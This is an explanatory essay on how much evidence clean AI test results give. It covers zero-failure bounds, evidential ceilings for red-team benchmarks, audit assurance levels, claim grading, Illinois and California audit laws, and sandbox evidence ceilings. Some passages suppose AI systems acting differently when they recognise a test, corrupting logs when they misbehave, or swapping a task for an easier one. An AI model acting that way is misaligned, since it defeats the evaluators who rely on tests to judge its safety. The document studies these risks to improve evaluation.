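A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which no amount of testing can. Engineers could prove, for example, that the code of a gateway between an agent and the internet blocks every file without a signed approval. But if the agent can save a file to a folder that another program copies to the cloud, the file leaves without going through the gateway. The proof is still correct, and it is conclusive for the claim about the gateway's code. The claim that no unapproved file leaves the machine also requires evidence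 that there is no other way out.

Proofs can still greatly reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that should fail at most once in a billion uses. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers everything except cases that make up a millionth of all uses, about 3,000 runs of those cases without a failure are enough.

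Even a small chance that an assumption is false can spoil this. If the proof's assumptions have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the program would then fail once in 100 uses, that possibility alone adds an expected failure rate of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the target.

### The zero-failure bound

Clean runs put a likely upper limit on an agent's failure rate, but they cannot show that it never fails. If an agent has probability p of failing in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 10%, the chance of 29 clean runs in a row is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%.

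By convention, n clean runs exclude a failure rate of p at 95% confidence if an agent with that rate would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
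| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Solving for p instead gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 clean runs. The hypothetical assessor can therefore exclude a failure rate of about 1%, if the runs meet the conditions discussed below, but not a rate of 1 in 500.

For small rates, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces its use in medicine, where some researchers have urged doctors to report an upper limit for complications that haven't occurred yet.

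The 95% describes the test, not the chance that the agent is good. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents fail in 1% of runs and the other 100 never fail. After 300 runs each, about 44 of the 900 will have had no failures, as will all of the other 100. Nearly a third of the agents with no failures therefore have the 1% failure rate that the test was meant to rule out.

The confidence level is also a choice. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in a simulated environment, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it would need 59.

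Some researchers already report clean results as upper limits. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method produced no false positives on 20 components with nothing to find. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate, below a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance, and explicitly does not claim that the method has no false positives. An assessor can also do the calculation before testing. *RubricWorld* (2026) classes a quantity as "unsupported" if the sample is too small to establish the required limit even with a perfect result. By that rule, an assessor who can do only 20 runs knows before testing that they cannot rule out a failure rate of 10%.

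### What the bound depends on

The derivation treats the 300 runs as independent. If the assessor wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times, and the agent always handles a given task the same way, the runs amount to 30 independent trials, which exclude only failure rates of about 9.5% or higher.

Repeated runs are usually only partly alike. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adjusts for this with a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar trials and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly. Either way, the assessor needs an estimate of the correlation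 from another source, because 300 identical results contain no variation from which to estimate it.

The choice of what to count can change the claim. Kaur cites the report Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023, in which the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures aren't enough to work out the failure rate per response.

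The derivation also assumes that the scorer recognises every failure. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests this assumption for agents that work with patients' medical records. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, and made 416 altered copies with one clinical error each. In 38 copies, the error was skipping a laboratory check that should have come before an order, and the benchmark's own grader passed all 38. With that grader, an agent that always skipped the check could pass 3,800 runs. AI judges that saw only the final answer also failed to distinguish faulty runs from correct ones with the same answer, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. A combination of AI judges and a rule-based checker with the full medical record caught 97% of the planted errors, though natural errors may be harder to catch.

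If a scorer misses only some failures, the assessor can correct for it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human-checked results to estimate how often an AI judge detects real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The rate of flags to expect is then:

false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate

If a judge catches 70% of failures and never raises a false alarm, it flags 0.7% of runs when the true failure rate is 1%. Ruling out that failure rate then takes 427 clean runs instead of 299, and somewhat more if the 70% estimate is itself uncertain. In the invented case, the assessor checked half of the results by hand. If the assessor chose that half at random and the automatic scoring of the other half would have missed every failure, only 150 runs count, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 2%.

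Finally, the tests must resemble real use. An agent might leak files only from shared drives, which most customers use but the test machine doesn't have. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that testers won't find a harm their test set leaves out, however thoroughly they search the set. Gaikwad also found that a current model gave harmful responses to non-English prompts, a failure that English benchmarks miss.

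Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. The harmful requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collections are meant to imitate attackers, and most users aren't attackers. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

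### The evidential ceiling

The zero-failure bound uses only the chance that an unsafe system would pass the test. To judge how much a clean result should change their view, readers also need the chance that an acceptable system would pass. Kaur uses both to analyse red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The paper compares two hypotheses about a model, one that its risk is elevated and its harm rate is p_u, and the other that its risk is acceptable and its harm rate is p_s. In the main examples, p_s is half of p_u.

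The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. Multiplying the odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget.

Reassuring and incriminating results have separate ceilings. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, the most incriminating result would be a harmful response to every prompt. When one harm rate is twice the other, that result would multiply the odds of elevated risk by 2^n, an astronomical number even for a small benchmark, which has no bearing on what a clean result is worth. The most reassuring result is no harmful responses at all, and its likelihood ratio has a closed form:

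[(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 0.77 times as likely to pass all of them as a model with a rate of 0.05%. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance of elevated risk would lower it only to 44% after a clean result. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the model with the higher rate is only 0.073 times as likely to pass, and the chance falls from 50% to about 7%. Clean results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer, because both kinds of model would nearly always pass.

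The same formula gives the number of independent clean trials needed to shift the odds by a given factor:

| Shift towards acceptable risk | 1% or 0.5% | 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.001% or 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, a benchmark with no failures cannot even double the odds of acceptable risk when the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur suggests that in that case testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every shift in the 1% column but only for the smallest shift in the 0.1% column.

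For the invented agent, the likelihood ratio after 300 clean runs is 0.22 when comparing a 1% failure rate with a 0.5% rate. The runs exclude 1% at 95% confidence, yet a reader who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the 1% rate an 18% chance. The clean record favours the 0.5% rate less strongly than the 95% might suggest, because an agent with that rate would have had only a 22% chance of a clean record.

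Re-labelling the same results cannot raise either ceiling, because calling 520 clean prompts "conclusive" adds no evidence. Re-scoring the original outputs with a scorer that detects more of the harm can help, because it changes the rates being compared.

Kaur's most surprising result is that a clean benchmark can carry more evidence than a single observed harm. With 520 prompts, it does so when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. At 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. But at that rate, a single harm also points towards acceptable risk, because an elevated-risk model should have produced about five. The clean result outweighs a single harm that points towards elevated risk only when the elevated rate is between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer harms, the single harm is stronger evidence, and at one in 100,000 it carries over 250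 times as much evidence as the clean result.

Those comparisons concern rates, but Kaur uses a different calculation for the claim that a model can produce a harmful output at all. If a testing procedure would wrongly report a reproduced failure once in 100 attempts on a model that can't produce the output, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by about 100. If the harm is rare, finding no failures barely changes those odds, however many prompts the testers used.

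Skilled attackers can get much more evidence from each trial. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of elevated-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. When such a campaign fails, the odds of acceptable risk rise ninefold. A benchmark with a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 prompts to produce the same shift. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a failed attack provides. To measure the 90% figure, testers need a model known to have the dangerous capability, and few developers report such a measurement. Testers must also count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker sent a hundred messages, because each message depended on the last.

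Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and takes the harm rates from sparse published estimates. The calculation is most useful for planning a test, when the assessor can try several plausible rates and check whether any clean result could support the intended claim.

The evidential ceiling limits the force of one result. A claim ceiling limits a whole conclusion across several aspects of the evidence. It is the strongest claim class that the lowest-graded necessary dimension permits. Two independent clean benchmarks that each shift the odds by a factor of 13.7 together shift them by nearly 190, far beyond the ceiling of either one, but a second benchmark would not raise a claim ceiling set by poor access. Models that recognise tests are a partial exception to the gain from combining results. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being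 tested, all the results together can reveal no more than that strategy does. Kaur has no general rule for combining the ceilings of different kinds of evidence and leaves that as an open problem.

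## Graded claims in AI evaluation reports

AI assessors have not yet agreed on a set of grades. Some of the proposals published in 2026 grade an audit as a whole, while others grade single claims or pieces of evidence. "Limited" may therefore mean very different things in different reports.

### Grades for a whole audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the outside audits they recommend. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. It rises with the time the auditor spends and the access the company allows, and each level includes the access of the levels below it.

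| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, including its reasoning text; a few internal documents about the system | That most of the company's statements about itself are true |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
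| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The inside of every model; training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

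After three weeks of testing through an API, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that appear only with skilled prompting, and would not notice a second system that the company never mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor can rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, auditors should catch most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues accept that readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such readers, including governments that might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

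In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

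The name of AAL-1 comes from accounting. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries give either limited or reasonable assurance, and that aviation and nuclear power also use the term reasonable assurance. But none of the AALs is called reasonable assurance, so the levels don't translate directly into accountants' terms. AAL-2 is like a financial audit in that the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them, whereas a financial auditor has to assess the risk of fraud. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues found no well-defined equivalent in the auditing literature and turned to the verification of arms control treaties.

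An AAL also combines the depth of an audit with how much of the company it covers. Suppose a company gives an outside team complete access to one model for two years and no access to anything else. That access would suit AAL-3, but AAL-3 presumptively covers all of the company's activities. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to require this, because an audit can be right about a company's best-known product while an internal tool with wider permissions is much more dangerous. For a customer who uses only the audited model, though, the two-year study could be far more useful than its AAL indicates.

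The level is meant to show how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how well the company did. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor could, in principle, be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Most of their examples are favourable because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes. If companies do, high levels will usually appear alongside favourable findings, and readers may come to treat "AAL-3" as a mark of a safe company.

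*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a separate proposal, uses assurance levels to restrict what an issuer can publish. A Profile is a short document about one deployment of an AI agent, signed by the deployment's owner and the issuer. It may contain only conclusions that its assurance level supports. It must also state its validity period, the actions the agent may and may not take, and the changes that would void the Profile. If the developer of the invented file-sending agent had agreed to such rules, it could not have used 300 clean runs to support a claim that gave no date, version or conditions.

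### Grades for each claim

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) grades each claim separately. A claim is "supported (bounded)" if adequate evidence supports it for a stated population, version, period and set of conditions. It is "refuted" if admissible evidence shows a violation of a required condition, and "unresolved" if the evidence has a crucial weakness. The fourth status, "not applicable", requires a written justification that someone else can review.

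For a claim about a failure rate, the assessor must set the highest tolerable rate before testing. The results support the claim only if the upper confidence limit is no higher than that rate. The 300 clean runs in the invented case give an upper limit of 0.99%, so they support "the agent fails in at most 1% of runs" for the tested version and environment. If the developer had promised 0.5%, the same runs would not be enough to settle the claim. Setting the rate in advance prevents the developer from choosing 1% because 300 clean runs are just enough to support it.

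One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The 1% claim would then be unresolved, because the true rate could be above or below 1%. The claim that "the agent never sends files out without permission" would be refuted. The developer's original sentence, which covers real use, is unresolved even without a failure, because the assessor tested the agent only in an environment that differs from real use.

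Srivastava grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence on a separate scale:

- I0: the team that builds or operates the system
- I1: another team in the same reporting line
- I2: an independent function in the same organisation with its own reporting line
- I3: an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome

A claim can be supported at I0, and it can be unresolved at I3 if, for example, the independent tester ran too few tests. The scale has no obvious place for a common kind of assessor, an outside firm that hopes the developer will hire it again and might lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable.

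Safeguards have a third scale, again with four levels. At L0, the safeguard exists. At L1, somebody has reviewed its design, and at L2, somebody has measured its effectiveness against thresholds fixed in advance. At L3, an independent party has verified those measurements. A safeguard that misses its threshold stays at L1 even though somebody measured it. A team that tests its own safeguard can reach L2 at most.

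The decision to deploy is a separate record with its own rules. Nobody may approve full deployment while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. The organisation could allow restricted use, but only with a proven safeguard that prevents that harm. Under Srivastava's rules, offering the file-sending agent to only 5% of customers would not be enough, because it would reduce the number of leaks without preventing any particular leak.

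The method produces a careful record, but the system it describes may still be unsafe if the tests were poor. Srivastava acknowledges this and presents the method as a specification with seven hypotheses for others to test, without claiming that it improves decisions.

"Unresolved" can also hide a great deal. The assessor may have run no tests, run too few, or run plenty and been unable to interpret the results. *AgentEval* (2026), which sets out a method for testing agents that act over many steps, keeps the reasons for unresolved outcomes in the report and calculates two figures. If n₊ is the number of times the agent met its obligation, n₋ the number of times it did not, and N the number of opportunities, then:

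satisfaction among decided cases = n₊ ÷ (n₊ + n₋)

coverage = (n₊ + n₋) ÷ N

Suppose an agent has 300 opportunities to send a file without permission. The evaluator can decide what happened in 240 of them, and finds 228 acceptable and 12 unacceptable, so satisfaction is 95% and coverage is 80%. Across all 300, the rate of acceptable behaviour could be anywhere from 76%, if the agent misbehaved in all 60 undecided cases, to 96%, if it misbehaved in none. The true rate could be near 76% if the agent tends to corrupt its log when it misbehaves, because the evaluator would then have mostly good behaviour left to count.

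The test set-up also limits which claims a result can support. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations distinguishes three kinds of claim evaluators may want to make and matches each to a suitable harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tracks its progress. A model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its work and retries failed actions, yet never finish it in a simpler one. If the harness in the invented case stopped every run at the first error, the test may have recorded no leaks partly because the agent seldom got as far as handling a file.

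### Grades for the evidence behind a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades evidence automatically, using AI agents to check another agent's finished work, such as a repaired program. One agent lists what must be checked, based on the task description and some facts about the starting files. It doesn't see the finished work or the other agent's account of it, which stops the agent being checked from quietly replacing the task with an easier one. Other agents propose the checks, run them and review the results, and ordinary software with fixed rules then works out the verdict.

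Each piece of evidence has a basis and a strength. The basis is the "record" if the evidence comes from the log of what the first agent did, and the "world" if it comes from examining or running what that agent delivered. The strength is either "limited" or "conclusive". A successful test in the first agent's log is evidence from the record. If the verifier runs the delivered program on every input the task allows, it has conclusive evidence from the world. If it only reads the code carefully and reasons that it should work, its evidence is limited.

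| Verdict on the finished work | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| VERIFIED | Every required check holds, all the evidence is conclusive, and some of it comes from the world |
| SUPPORTED | Every required check holds and some of the evidence comes from the world, but at least one piece is limited |
| PARTIAL | Every check that ran holds, but at least one could not run |
| UNVERIFIED | Every check holds but all the evidence comes from the record, or a check failed to finish |
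| REFUTED | Conclusive evidence shows that the work violates a requirement |

A SUPPORTED verdict comes with a list of the assumptions a sceptic would have to accept. In this respect it is more like an auditor's qualified opinion, which states a specific reservation, than like limited assurance.

Limited evidence can help support the work but can never refute it. A weak sign of danger still counts as a failed check, so the work cannot receive a VERIFIED or SUPPORTED verdict until another check resolves the question. This matters for safety, where a weak sign of danger often deserves more attention than a weak sign that all is well.

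In one case, a benchmark gave full marks to a fast program for a standard calculation on tables of numbers after checking its answers on only one table of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 tables and found one where rounding errors made the program fail the test given in the task description. Anybody can run the program on that table, so the refutation doesn't depend on trusting the verifier.

Sun and colleagues also used the verdicts to choose the best of five attempts at each programming task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts passed the benchmark and others failed, the system ranked a passing attempt first 30 times. A method that scored the written record with the same language model did so 24 times. The comparison may somewhat overstate how well the verdicts did, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed.

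In two of the six misses, the system gave a failing attempt its top verdict because the checks relied on files the first agent had produced. The rules for combining evidence are strict, but language models still choose the checks and review the evidence, and they may wrongly accept some of it as conclusive.

### Limited, qualified and conclusive as a ladder

No published scheme appears to use "limited", "qualified" and "conclusive" as its three grades. Sun and colleagues come closest, with limited evidence ranked below conclusive evidence. The following ladder is only an illustration of what happens when an assessor puts the three words in order:

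1. Limited: the assessor did a small amount of work and found nothing wrong.
2. Qualified: the assessor did thorough work and supports the claim, except for a stated matter.
3. Conclusive: no further admissible evidence would overturn the assessor's finding.

Suppose three firms examine the same file-sending agent.

The first firm spends four months on the evaluation, with full access. It checks 3,000 independent runs by hand and finds no leaks. However, the developer cannot provide a shared drive, so the firm does not test how the agent handles files stored on one, and its report is therefore "qualified".

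The second firm tests the agent through its API for a week. In 60 runs, 20 of them with a shared drive, it finds no leaks and no particular reason for a reservation, and its report is "limited".

The third firm spends two days investigating a customer's complaint and produces a "conclusive" report. It establishes from the log, the instructions and the received file that the agent sent a payroll file to a stranger without permission.

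The ladder puts the first report above the second, but whether it is more useful depends on the customer. If the runs resemble real use, the upper limits on the failure rate at 95% confidence are:

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the agent's own machine | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| Files on a shared drive | No limit | 13.9% |

A customer without shared drives should strongly prefer the first report. A customer who keeps everything on a shared drive gets a weak answer from the second report and none from the first. The ladder cannot rank the two reports correctly for both customers, even with finer grades.

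One report outranks another on the same claim when it is at least as strong in every respect that matters to readers and stronger in at least one. If the second firm had also skipped shared drives, the first report would be better for every customer, because it would have the same gap and much more evidence elsewhere. The first report would also be clearly better if the first firm had included a shared drive in a few hundred of its runs.

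The third report is more troublesome because it has the highest grade, yet it is the only one that should stop a customer from believing the developer's sentence. A customer who sees that "conclusive" is the top grade and reads no further could buy the agent because of it. The report also partly fits the description of "limited", since the firm did only two days' work. A small investigation can settle a question about one event, so even the amount of work and the strength of the evidence don't always increase together.

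The third report also does not contradict the first, and neither finding is a higher or lower grade of the other. An agent that leaks a file once in 10,000 runs on average has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a leak.

Other scales also combine the quality of the evidence with the quality of the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses four ratings. The lowest means the assessor had inadequate access, and the next means access was adequate but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. A customer who sees the lowest rating should ask for another assessment, while one who sees the next has a reason to avoid the system.

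### Reporting the parts separately

The simplest repair is to report the level of work, the reservations and the direction of the finding separately, next to the exact claim. For the claim that the agent does not send files out without permission, the three reports would become:

| | First firm | Second firm | Third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of work | Four months, full access, 3,000 runs | One week, API access, 60 runs | Two days on one incident, with the log, the instructions and the received file |
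| Reservations | No tests with shared drives | No particular matter | No estimate of how often this happens |
| Direction of the finding | For the claim: no leaks observed | For the claim: no leaks observed | Against the claim: one verified leak |

With this layout, the third report no longer looks like the best endorsement, and a customer with shared drives can see the problem with the first. Assessors would not have to collect anything new. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template for assessors, already has spaces for the people they interviewed and the documents they reviewed, which would be a good start on describing the level of work.

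"Qualified" is still useful in such a report if it keeps its meaning from auditing, which would be that the second row contains a specific and important reservation, whatever the first row contains. "Conclusive" could describe a particular finding, such as the verified leak, but should not appear without it. For example, "The assessor has conclusive evidence that the agent leaked a payroll file" is hard to misunderstand, but "assurance grade: conclusive" does not specify what the evidence established.

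Srivastava's scheme separates a claim's status from the assessor's independence, but the status combines which way the evidence points with whether it is adequate. This seems harmless for most purposes, because "supported" and "refuted" make the direction clear and "unresolved" doesn't imply one.

### The case for a single ladder

A table takes longer to read than a single word, and many readers will see only a press release or a line in a product comparison. A developer who may quote any row separately will choose the most flattering one. From the first report, it could accurately advertise "four months of independent testing with full access" while leaving out the shared drives.

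If an assessment gives a single grade and the rules allow the developer to publish only what that grade supports, as they do for a Reliability Profile, extra work on one aspect of the evidence can't distract readers from a gap elsewhere. The assessor also has to decide how serious a reservation is, instead of leaving that to customers, who know much less about AI agents and can't study a table for each product when comparing fifty of them.

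A single ranking also works well when everyone uses it for the same decision. Sun and colleagues rank a REFUTED attempt below an UNVERIFIED one, although the evidence about the refuted attempt is better. Someone choosing which program to use has good reason to do the same, because an unverified program might work, while a refuted one has a known fault.

There is some evidence that a single grade can preserve most of the information. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem et al., 2026) grades audits of AI agents and compares the grades with the worst-case assurance each kind of audit gives in a mathematical model. Across 64 possible combinations of audit features, the grade accounts for 77% of the variation in assurance. Of the 1,158 pairs of combinations with different grades, the higher-graded one gives more assurance in 70.5%, the same amount in 24.2%, and less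 in 5.4%.

The ranking is wrong only about one time in 20, which would be good enough for many purposes. But in 279 of the 280 tied pairs, neither audit gives any assurance in the worst case, so a buyer could pay for a higher grade and get no added assurance. Ghanem and colleagues also chose the model's parameters instead of measuring them from real audits. Moderate changes to those parameters alter the amounts of assurance but not the order of the eight main configurations.

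A single ladder is easiest to defend when it ranks only the support for one fixed claim. An assessor could grade that support "weak", "moderate" or "strong", report any verified failure separately, and print important reservations on the same line as the grade. The first firm's headline would then be "strong support, except for shared drives". That is short enough for a product comparison, and a developer who left out the exception would be misquoting the assessor.

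### What state laws require

A law can require an audit without specifying how much assurance the auditor must give. Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers of the most capable models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a July 2026 summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, neither California nor New York required independent audits at the time.

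The auditor in Illinois checks compliance with the Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The audit therefore partly checks whether a company has kept its own promises, which may be too modest.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the requirements or materially departed from them. The report must also cover the developer's governance and internal controls, the auditor's methods, and any conflicts of interest. The compliance statement shows whether the finding is favorable and gives some of the reservations, while the description of methods should show how much work the auditor did. The law firm does not list a named level of assurance among the required subjects.

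"Substantial compliance" describes how well the company must behave, but it leaves open how sure the auditor must be. One auditor might read the company's policies for two weeks and find nothing to suggest that it broke the rules, while another might spend six months testing whether staff follow those policies. Both could write that the company "substantially complied", although an accountant would call the first conclusion limited assurance at best. The Act does help the more thorough auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, auditors must have access to the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones.

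California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits in September 2026. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that Senate Bill 813 establishes a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. In the version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, the auditors' duties apply to any independent AI audit that another state law requires.

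Under that version, auditors had to follow "generally accepted industry best practices" suited to the system, which left the level of assurance to the industry. One registered auditor could examine a model for three weeks through an API, another could examine the same model for a year with full access, and both could plausibly claim to have followed best practice.

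## How the weakest evidence dimension sets the ceiling

A claim's ceiling is the lowest grade among the evidence dimensions that the claim depends on. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives such a rule for tests in sandboxes, the controlled environments in which developers try out AI systems before release. A sandbox in this sense could be a driving simulator, a small working water plant or a set of imitation websites. Once someone has graded the evidence, computing the ceiling is easier than deciding which dimensions the claim depends on. Two assessors with identical test records could choose different dimensions and arrive at different ceilings.

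### The rule

Singh and colleagues list fifteen dimensions of evidence. Among them are how closely the simulated world resembles the real one, whether the records show what happened, whether somebody else could rerun the test, whether the testers attacked the system, and whether results in the sandbox agree with results outside it. An assessor grades each dimension for one particular claim, using five words:

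| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | There are documented measurements, and records that a reviewer can inspect |
| Moderate | The evidence is documented and plausible, but some validation, calibration, independent repetition or record-keeping is incomplete |
| Weak | The evidence is partial or indirect, relies on undocumented settings, or has little to do with the conditions or attacks that matter most in real use |
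| Absent | The claim needs this evidence and there is none |
| Unclear | There is too little public information to tell |

The scale uses words because numbers would suggest a precision that the evidence rarely has. "Unclear" is not a step on the scale, and graders may not replace it with a guessed grade. But it counts as Absent in computing the ceiling, so a developer gains nothing by leaving a matter vague.

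The other four grades run in the order Absent < Weak < Moderate < Strong, and the rule is:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d in Rel(D)

D is the claim about real use. Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions, those whose failure alone would break the argument for the claim, and e(d) is the grade of dimension d. A claim with four necessary dimensions graded Strong, Strong, Moderate and Weak has a ceiling of Weak, and raising the Moderate grade to Strong would not change it. If two dimensions are Weak, both have to improve before the ceiling rises.

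The ceiling is not the probability that the system is safe. Even a Strong ceiling only removes an objection to the claim, because pieces of evidence that are each sound may not fit together. Singh and colleagues give the example of a well-calibrated model of a machine connected to the wrong clock.

### From a claim to its ceiling

Suppose a company's driving software completes nearly every trip in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and the company concludes that the software is safe on city streets. This is the first of four cases that Singh and colleagues work through.

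The assessor first writes down the claim, here "the software is safe in city traffic", and then looks for ways it could be false even though the simulated trips went well. Real cameras may perform worse in rain than simulated ones. The car's computer may take longer to decide when to brake than the simulation allowed for. Or success in the simulator may be a poor guide to success on the road. Any of these would invalidate the argument, so sensor match, timing and transfer to real roads are all necessary dimensions.

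Singh and colleagues want an assessor to justify this list of dimensions using the hazards and threats to the particular system and any applicable safety standards. Where no standard settles the choice, the assessor has to state the judgement openly. Nobody may drop a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient.

In the case as described, the testers have excellent control over the simulated traffic, so that dimension is graded Strong. The sensors are graded Moderate. Nobody has measured the car's own hardware or compared the results with real driving, so timing and transfer are both Weak, and so is the ceiling.

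To raise the ceiling, the company would need to both time the real computer under load and compare simulated trips with road tests, because the two grades are tied for weakest. Or it can make a smaller claim, such as "the software handled these recorded scenarios in the simulator". That claim does not mention real roads, so evidence on timing and transfer is no longer necessary, and the ceiling could be Strong if the records are complete.

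Small differences in wording can change which evidence dimensions a claim depends on. "Anyone who reruns these scenarios will get the same result" is also a claim only about the simulator, but it depends on reproducibility. If some of the maps or version numbers are missing, reproducibility is Moderate at best, and so is the ceiling.

When a developer tests in several stages, the strength of the evidence linking those stages also limits the rating. A robot's control software might run first in a fully simulated factory and later on real hardware. If the evidence that simulated results carry over to real hardware is weak, a claim about real factories that relies on the simulated runs can't be rated above Weak, however easy those runs are to repeat.

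### The four cases

The other three cases involve a program that detects attacks on a water plant, an agent that uses websites and software tools, and a robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements.

| Test | Claim that goes too far | Weakest necessary evidence | Ceiling | Narrowed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in the CARLA simulator | It is safe to deploy in cities | Timing and transfer to real roads (Weak) | Weak | It handled the recorded scenarios |
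| Attack detector on SWaT, a water-plant testbed with real controllers | It protects some other water plant | Resemblance to the attacks that plant would face; transfer between plants (Weak) | Weak | It behaved this way on this plant, against these attacks |
| Agent in WebArena and ToolSandbox, which supply imitation websites and tools | It is safe to use with real accounts | Evidence that permission controls contain the agent's power over real accounts (Absent) | Absent | It completed the tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox |
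| Robot arm in simulation, with some paired tests on real robots | It is safe to work alongside people | Contact forces, timing, and tests of attacks and faults (Weak) | Weak | It compares this way with other control programs on ordinary tasks, under the paired conditions |

All four have at least one Strong grade. The web agent's test has complete records and anyone can repeat it. But nobody has shown what would stop the agent from misusing a real account, and even the best records of simulated shopping trips can't provide that evidence.

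The robot case has the most varied evidence. The paired tests support a comparison between control programs on ordinary tasks, so transfer is Moderate for those tasks. The ceiling stays at Weak because a robot that picks up cups well may still press too hard on someone's hand.

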